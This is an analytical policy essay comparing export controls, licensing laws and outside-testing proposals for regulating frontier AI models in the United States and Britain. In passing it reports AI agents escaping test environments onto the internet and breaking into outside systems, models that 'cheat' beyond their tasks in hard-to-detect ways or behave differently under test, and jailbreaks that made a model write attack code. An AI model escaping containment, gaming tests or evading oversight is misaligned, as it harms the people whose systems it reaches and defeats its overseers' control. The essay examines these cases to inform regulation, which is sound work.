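BIS has since found a way to regulate rented chips under existing law. The rule that ended the Diffusion Rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Shipping a chip is clearly an export, so BIS can attach conditions to its later use. It has no such export to attach conditions to when a model never leaves an American server.

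### Other powers the President could use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions, is broader in one respect, because it lets the President restrict transactions and dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest after declaring an emergency. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act protects "informational materials", and Legion argues in its lawsuit that this protection covers Anthropic's models. The Treasury office that runs the sanctions also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, as Harvard Law Review points out.

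The Defense Production Act comes closer to a domestic licence. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering power to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump later revoked. The act also lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defence. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory give scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work. LawAI considers this unlikely because no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act ran only to September 2025, so any use now depends on a later extension. LawAI concludes that existing powers are not enough to create a full licensing regime.

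### The two instruments side by side

No frontier AI licensing law exists, so the right-hand column describes what a competently drafted one could contain.

| | Export controls, as Commerce used them in June | Licensing law with a suspension power |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The United States, against foreign users | The public, against any user and against the model itself |
| What triggers action | An export, or the risk of one | A licensed step such as training or release; later, a breach or new danger |
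| Published standard | "Unacceptable risk", with no criteria for models | Conditions in the statute or regulations |
| Notice | None required | Before a refusal or suspension, except in emergencies |
| Evidence | BIS need not disclose it | The developer submits tests; the regulator gives reasons |
| Appeal | Mostly within the department | A hearing, then a court |
| Speed | Hours | Weeks or months for a licence; hours for an emergency suspension |
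| Reach over citizens | Very little at home | Full |
| Reach over internal use | Foreign staff only | Everyone, if the law covers internal use |

Some of these differences come from how the Commerce Department acted. The Diffusion Rule had a numerical threshold and a public comment period, so export controls can have a published standard. A licensing law could lack one if officials classified the criteria. Even government testing does not require secrecy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under powers set out in a public statute.

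The statute itself, by contrast, weakens appeals. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The exemption is old, and ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under an earlier export law as "final and unreviewable". A company can probably still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it would struggle to argue that officials misjudged the evidence. The four House members had to ask by letter what tests Commerce had relied on, whether other models had the same capability and what would get the order lifted. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

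Export law does apply to American citizens in one situation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) requires Americans to get a licence for certain activities that support foreign military intelligence, even when they handle no controlled item. These rules do not cover an American who uses a jailbroken model to attack an American hospital, because nothing has gone to a foreigner.

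Export controls also restrict internal use only partly. A company under an export order could let an all-American team go on using the model to build its successor. It is uncertain how much excluding foreign staff would slow a lab. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70 percent and conclude that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the ban does not apply. But the restriction also extends to the lab's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business could be responsible for a deemed export if its own foreign staff use an internal tool that passes their requests to a controlled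 model.

### A jailbreak on the third day

Suppose a company releases a model on Monday. On Thursday another firm tells the government that it has bypassed the safeguards and made the model write working attack code.

Under export law, officials need only decide that there is an unacceptable risk of the model reaching a hostile military-intelligence service. BIS can send the company a letter the same afternoon. The company must then obtain a licence or cut off foreign persons, including its own foreign engineers. If it has checked its customers' nationality, it can keep serving Americans, including any American criminal who has learned the technique. Otherwise it has to shut the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. Officials may tell the company little about what they found, and they have no deadline for reviewing the order. They can also revisit the matter after lifting it. When Lutnick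 partly relaxed the June controls, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Under a licensing statute, the regulator would already have the company's safety tests, and the licence could set how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspension. On Thursday afternoon, the regulator would pass the report to the company, and both would try the technique on older models. If those models could reproduce the attack code, as in June, the regulator would probably order a fix and leave the new model online. If the technique instead unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, the regulator could suspend the model that night for every user, including Americans, while letting safety staff keep working on it. As under the FRONTIER Act, the company could request a hearing,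 and the suspension would expire on a fixed date.

Licensing could easily go worse than this. If the statute required a hearing before any suspension, attackers would have days or weeks to use the jailbreak. The agency might also be slow to admit that it was wrong to approve the model only days earlier. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the June order on the ground that it is more cautious to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for emergency suspension, which a licensing law could allow, but it does not justify making the company wait indefinitely for the merits to be settled.

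### Complements more than substitutes

Export controls have the great advantage of already existing. A licensing law would have to pass Congress, and then an agency would have to hire people who can judge frontier models. Export controls also cover American-origin items wherever they are, so BIS can restrict a foreign data centre's transfer of an American model's weights to a third country. A domestic licence can require a lab to guard its weights, but it gives the regulator no power over a foreign company that obtains them. Neither instrument physically prevents theft, though prosecutors can bring export charges against intermediaries.

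Export controls and a licensing law cannot replace each other, because export controls do little about a dangerous American user or a model that causes harm without anyone intending it, and a licence would not decide which foreign governments may have a copy of the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home instead. Their argument is strong against cutting off ordinary foreign customers, who can turn to other suppliers, but much weaker against controls on the weights.

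The two instruments overlap when the government wants to shut down a released model quickly. Unless a licensing law said otherwise, BIS could send a letter to a developer the day after the licensing agency cleared its model. Officials in a hurry would be tempted to, because the letter needs no hearing and courts can barely review it. Congress could prevent this by giving the licensing agency sole power over domestic shutdowns and leaving BIS in charge of weights and foreign access.

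## The case for a licence before training or release

A shutdown power works only if the worst harm has not yet happened and the company still controls every copy of the model. Supporters of licensing doubt that a regulator can rely on either condition with the most dangerous models, so they want a public authority to give permission before such models are trained or released.

### Why permission should come first

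Some of the harms that supporters of licensing fear are irreversible. Sanders has spoken of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A court can order compensation afterwards, but it can't undo the deaths. Smith traces much of the support for licensing to this worry.

Liability also gives a company too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would earn an extra $15 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for a few more months, and that early release carries a 1 percent chance of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, which makes its own expected loss only $10 billion, and early release pays. (The figures are invented,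 but the problem arises whenever the possible damage is much larger than the company.)

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Each of them may sincerely want to slow down but expect to lose customers to competitors by doing it alone. A licence requirement would bind all the American labs at once.

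*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, lists commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That criticism is now too sweeping. On 30 November, Common Dreams reported, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and its competitors did not have to match it.

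A regulator can also lose its chance to act before a developer releases a model. Smith gives the example of another country stealing a model that is still in training from a data centre with weak security. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, let alone the higher levels needed to stop the hacking units of a major state.

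In the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, over 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office. A government with the power to block would not have known to use it. Requiring a licence would not have alerted the government either, but an inspector who examined the test environment beforehand might have found the way out.

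Finally, the developer is in the best position to produce the evidence, because it has the model, the test results and the engineers who understand them. Belfield thinks the extra work would be modest, because a company already plans a training run of this size and assesses its risks. Casar argues more broadly that leaving companies to set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right about new drugs and aircraft, but companies sell most other products, including nearly all software, without prior approval. The case for a licence therefore has to rest on frontier models being unusually dangerous.

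These arguments support some licences better than others. Nobody can recall published weights, so approval before publication has the clearest justification. A model can be stolen or escape at any time from training onwards, which is a reason to impose security conditions before a run starts. The case for approval before release is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can more easily correct a mistake by withdrawing it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Withdrawal would come too late, however, if somebody had already used the model to obtain, say, a workable design for a virus.

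### What happened to the proposals of 2023

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That May, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Congress did not create the agency. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

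In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting to give regulators advance notice of new developments. To enforce the standards, they suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. They were cautious about licensing because they thought that applying it to the models that existed then could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks.

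Governments adopted the milder parts of the licensing proposals. Belfield lists President Biden's 2023 executive order, the EU's AI Act and a draft Chinese law among the measures that gave extra scrutiny to models above a compute threshold. Biden's order required developers to submit reports but did not require them to get permission.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley went further in the framework they announced in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could also audit licensed companies. The framework was an outline for a law, and Congress never passed one.

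When the two senators introduced S. 2938 in 2025, they now proposed to start with testing instead of licensing. The Energy Department would run a testing programme and use the results to help develop standards and licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also draw up options for government oversight, possibly including nationalisation, in case the tests suggested that superintelligence was near. Testing first makes some sense, since an agency that has never tested a frontier model would have little basis for refusing to license one. Other senators, including Angus King and Maggie Hassan, had earlier sponsored a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Commerce Department, which did not pass either.

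### From application to revocation

Each published proposal covers part of the process. Combined, they would work roughly as follows for a company that wants to train a frontier model.

The company first applies for a licence as a developer. The regulator examines how the company protects weights, which employees can access them, who can stop a training run, and how it has handled past incidents. The data centre may need its own licence.

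The company must then submit a safety case to get approval for the particular run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a general claim, such as that the planned run will not lead to a catastrophe, and divides it into narrower, checkable claims, such as that thieves could not copy the weights or that the model could not reach the internet during tests. Belfield would expect the case to cover the model's likely capabilities and risks, information security and the plans for testing. Independent assessors could review it before the regulator decides.

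Approval comes with conditions, such as security standards and tests at set points during training. Belfield describes a scheme for detecting secret training runs, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. Inspectors could also visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

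Once the model exists, the company submits a new safety case for its release, covering the actual model and its safeguards. If the regulator finds the evidence insufficient, Belfield suggests that it could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training with different data instead of refusing outright. Smith would have the developer monitor what users ask and how the model answers after release, and deal with new dangers as they appear.

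A release licence should probably expire after a year or less, because users keep discovering what a model can do and attackers keep finding jailbreaks. To renew it, the developer would have to update its safety case with what it had learned. The regulator could revoke the licence if the developer broke the conditions or a serious new danger emerged. That would take a hosted model out of use, but people could still use copies of published weights.

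There are two reasons to keep the developer licence separate from approval to train or release a model. First, a company with excellent security can still train a dangerous model, so a developer licence doesn't guarantee that everything the company builds is safe. Second, separate approvals give the regulator more proportionate penalties. It can refuse one release without affecting the company's other products, whereas revoking the developer licence would stop all the company's frontier work, and officials might hesitate to do that to a firm with millions of customers.

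The choice of regulator matters too, because federal agencies employ few people who understand these models. Smith sees advantages in the Commerce Department, which has experience with AI chips and export controls, and in the Energy Department, which has supercomputers, national laboratories and responsibility for nuclear secrets. Others want a new agency.

### ControlAI's licences and its later ban

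ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has published one of the more detailed plans for such an agency. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US government's AI testing institute into an independent commission outside the Commerce Department. The President would nominate its members, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from the companies could pay for it. (A bill in the New York State Legislature on advanced AI systems also provides for licence fees.)

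The commission would issue three licences:

- **Training:** for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Applicants would submit plans for managing risks, including how they would shut a system down.
- **Compute:** for data centres and cloud companies with a capacity above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
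- **Application:** for developers who build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product added no significant capabilities.

The compute threshold is very low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach it, and a data centre exactly at the threshold would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The licence would therefore cover many companies and universities that could not train a frontier model on their own hardware. ControlAI presumably wants to stop developers from splitting a large run among small sites, but a higher threshold would prevent this almost as well and leave the regulator with far fewer applicants.

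ControlAI would also prohibit AI systems outright from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks or from improving or developing other AI systems, even below the thresholds. In the British version of the plan, ControlAI adds that nobody should develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities.

More recently, ControlAI has drafted a British bill that does not involve licences. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. It would also criminalise automated AI research.

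Ministers would set precautions that developers must take to avoid making their models materially better at certain "precursor" skills, including hacking and manipulating people. These precautions would include filtering training data and not rewarding such behaviour. If a developer's work improved one of these skills anyway, a court would presume that it had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The government could inspect laboratories, suspend activities and issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time.

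Relying on prosecution instead of licensing spares officials from having to certify any model as safe, but a developer might not learn that it had broken the law until it was prosecuted. Under a licensing regime, it would find out whether it could proceed before spending billions on a training run.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). It is unlikely to become law, because private members' bills very rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*) and the government will not support this one, though it is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

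### The Sanders–Casar bill

The American bill would ban artificial superintelligence and require licences for other advanced models. Companies would submit plans for those models to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and obtain its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

Sanders and Casar narrowed the ban during September. The first definition they published covered AI that merely matched human performance, which could arguably have outlawed models already on sale. They had dropped that definition by 23 September, when they introduced the bill with a press release. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the release.

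The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which testers can look for in today's models, before any superintelligence exists. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. But the ban may cover too many systems. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive a person if told to bluff in a game, so the ban's scope depends heavily on how the department interprets it.

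Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading labs endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The House and Senate versions are both in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. Trump would still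 have to sign it, though, and he wants the United States to be the first to build superintelligence.

### Can anyone judge a safety case?

All of these licensing plans assume that a regulator can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor officials can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose. Companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. They were criticising Amodei's plan for mandatory testing and a power to block, but their objection applies even more to a licence, because a licence is the government's explicit approval of a model.

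The problem is more serious for some safety-case arguments than for others. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main arguments in *Safety Cases*. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, which testers can check by trying hard to make it do something dangerous. This argument was convincing for weak models, but it no longer works for cyberattacks when a developer's own tests show that its model is exceptionally good at them.

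The developer can instead argue that its safeguards would prevent disaster even if users or the model itself attempted something harmful. Outsiders can test this too, but with less certainty. The testers of Fable 5 accurately reported that they had found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon reported a narrower one two days after the launch. A regulator who relied on the testers would have needed to know how much they had left unexamined.

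The remaining arguments are much harder to assess. One is that the model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to, and the other is that AI advisers whose judgement has proved reliable consider it safe. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of trustworthiness if the model behaves differently elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute has studied models that "cheat" by going beyond their assigned task or breaking its rules, and its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to Mondaq. No regulator can yet verify that such a model is trustworthy.

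Supporters of licensing answer that if nobody can show that a model is safe, nobody should build it. This is reasonable if the possible harm is bad enough, but it turns the licence into a ban on models beyond a certain capability, and a legislature should know that when it votes. The greater danger may be that a regulator facing an impatient company and a White House worried about China would accept a weak safety case rather than refuse every application for years.

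Some parts of a safety case are much easier to judge, though. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner about the test environment. An inspector can check whether a supposedly closed environment has an internet connection without understanding how the model works. Regulators can also hire hackers to try to steal the weights. To stop developers from preparing a model for specific tests, regulators can run tests whose content the company never sees, which ControlAI's British bill would allow.

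When deciding whether to license a release, a regulator can also compare the new model with those already available, as Anthropic did after the Fable jailbreak. This can show whether releasing the model would add much risk, though it doesn't establish that the model is safe.

A regulator could therefore already license developers based on their security and make defensible decisions about many releases. It would have the weakest basis for approving training runs, because it would be judging a forecast. Training is also the stage where a licence would matter most if the main danger is a model that escapes before anyone has decided to release it. Belfield's gradual path from notification to approval would give officials time to learn from real cases, but in the meantime companies would train the next few generations of models without permission.

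## The case for outside testing with a government power to block

If nobody can yet judge a safety case for a model that doesn't exist, companies could build their models and have outsiders test them. Under this middle position, a developer needs no permission to train, use or release a model. Third-party evaluators, organisations independent of the developer, test it for a few catastrophic dangers, and the government can block it if the results are bad enough. Anthropic, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) all favour some version of this. By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their written plans differ on whether the testers' findings would be binding.

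### Why not a licence?

Amodei gives the fullest defence of this position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers of AI looked serious but nobody knew what form they would take, so early rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the worst risks. He says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary safety policy. When a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take 95 percent of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its own policy, but Congress rarely revises a statute quickly.

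Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. Because of Mythos, Amodei concluded that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. He thinks stricter measures may be necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

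This is a good argument for rules that officials can change easily, but a weaker one against licensing, since a regulator can revise licence conditions too. Amodei's favourite comparison supports licensing. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it.

Fear of political abuse is a better reason. A licensing agency can punish a company it dislikes by delaying its application, whereas officials who want to block a model have to act openly and give a reason. Officials can still use a power to block as a threat, and OpenAI's limited preview in June showed how well an unspoken threat can work. But a statute can at least let the company go to court.

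CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. This political record helps explain why so many proposals stop short of licensing, but it doesn't show whether those proposals would work.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* along with the essay. Under the framework, each covered developer would regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. The review would have to state whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

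Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. A government agency could act if a developer skipped the evaluation, chose an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court instead of imposing them itself, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

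In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators directly, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, as saying the draft sets an "absurdly high bar". On his reading, the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its findings but would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer.

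The draft is weaker than the June framework in one important way, since it replaces a "significant" risk with an imminent one, but it is stronger in another. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, pointed out that a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Labs would also have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. His reply appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

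### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It develops the middle position in more detail than any other bill with a published text.

The FRONTIER Act applies its toughest testing only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain one of the licensed verification organisations, which would report at least every six months on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Act treats that risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. After a critical report, the company would have 14 days to explain what it will do, and the organisation would have another week to judge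 whether that is enough.

The Act fines a company that fails to respond, but it doesn't clearly punish one that responds by rejecting the advice. A lab could therefore get a failing report every six months and carry on, unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Enforceable safety frameworks might close this gap. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, large developers would have to comply with their own, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce that duty. If a company promised in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, a judge could presumably hold it to that promise without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. How useful this would be depends on regulations that nobody has written yet.

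Emergency orders work faster. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and can skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too urgent to wait for them. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can apply to only some users or purposes, so the Secretary could cut off public access to a model but let safety researchers keep using it. Wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison.

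At the hearing described earlier, the developer can see the information the Secretary relied on. But the hearing officer works for the Commerce Department, and courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If the FRONTIER Act had governed the 18-day controls on Anthropic in June, the company would have received the reasons and a description of any fix that would satisfy the government, but it probably couldn't have got a court to review the evidence before the order ended.

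The Act would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could still send a letter like Lutnick's, which gave a different reason, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. The developer would then have to convince a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. Anthropic's draft is similarly unclear. Business Today reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own, while Cimino says that it would not replace export controls.

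### The Senate draft and three other plans

Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests and how much power the government would have, according to Stan. If the final text keeps the word "unsafe", the government could find that standard much easier to meet than "imminent catastrophic risk".

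OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes outside testing without giving the government power to block a release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

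This plan relies on embarrassing companies that release a model against the government's published advice. Such a company would look reckless, and might look worse in court if something went wrong. Companies do sometimes hold back without an order. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts that OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns at the end of September. But the plan offers no remedy if a company accepts the embarrassment and releases its model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of what the scheme needs, including thresholds and assessors, doesn't exist yet.

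In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that a new standards body, funded mostly by industry, do the testing. He bases it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal oversight. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

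That second stage is effectively a release licence, although a private body would grant it. Hassabis's plan therefore ends up closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act does, even though it starts with a voluntary scheme. The body's independence would depend heavily on its board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants most board members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

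The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, was less impressed with the voluntary stage, telling TechCentral that without penalties "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave its planned name. Hassabis has since given up running Google's AI work and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

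The last plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, gives the government the largest role. Federal examiners would test models and inspect developers' safety practices from the start, and officials would set minimum standards of protection that they could raise but never lower. Every rule would apply to internal use as well as release. Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research, and report any major change within four business days.

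In an emergency, a senior official could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### The proposals compared

The first table shows who would be tested, by whom, and which activities the government could stop. Amodei's essay doesn't have its own row because the June framework fills in its details.

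| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who approves and pays the tester | What a block can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Independent evaluator | Licensing and pooled funding are options | Mainly release |
| Anthropic, leaked draft | Frontier developers | Registered evaluator | Commerce registers; developer may pay | Development, release and internal use |
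| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; licensed evaluators only for the very largest | Verification organisation | Commerce licenses; developer hires | Development, release and internal use |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Unsettled | Unsettled | Release |
| OpenAI | Most capable models | CAISI, plus periodic outside assessors | CAISI certifies assessors; payment unspecified | Nothing |
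| Hassabis | Models that reach set scores on capability tests | Standards body | Mostly industry money, under federal oversight | Release |
| ARI | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year in training costs | Government, later joined by private verifiers | Government accredits; fees pass through its fund | Development, release and internal use |

The second shows how a block would work and what would happen to state law.

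| Proposal | What justifies a block | Who decides | Appeal | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | A missing or flawed evaluation, or a significant catastrophic risk | Agency or court | Fast court review | Stays, unless the federal law is very strong |
| Anthropic, leaked draft | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably an ordinary appeal | Gives way on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
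| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk, with the same figures | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Gives way in the same three areas |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The government; details unsettled | Federal court | Gives way; extent unclear |
| OpenAI | No block | Developer | None needed | Gives way on frontier safety |
| Hassabis | Failing the tests, once they are compulsory | Standards body | Unspecified | Unspecified |
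| ARI | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior official for 72 hours, then a court | Ordinary appeal | Stricter state rules stay |

### How close does a catastrophe have to be?

"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a demanding test because the government has to establish several things. Under the FRONTIER Act, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each would not count. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Finally, the risk must be "present or impending".

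The last condition could cause the most trouble. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus and that its safeguards are easy to bypass, but nobody knows of any plot to use the model this way. A licensing authority could refuse the release simply because the developer hadn't shown that the safeguards worked. Officials with only a power to block would have to argue that a catastrophe was imminent.

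The wording of the FRONTIER Act helps them somewhat, because it requires a present or impending *risk*, and a risk can exist today even if any deaths are years away. Read literally, that wording would let the Secretary act in the virus case. But a judge might give "imminent" its everyday meaning and ask whether an attack was close. Anthropic's draft seems to leave less room for the literal reading, particularly if Calvin is right that officials must also rule out every alternative.

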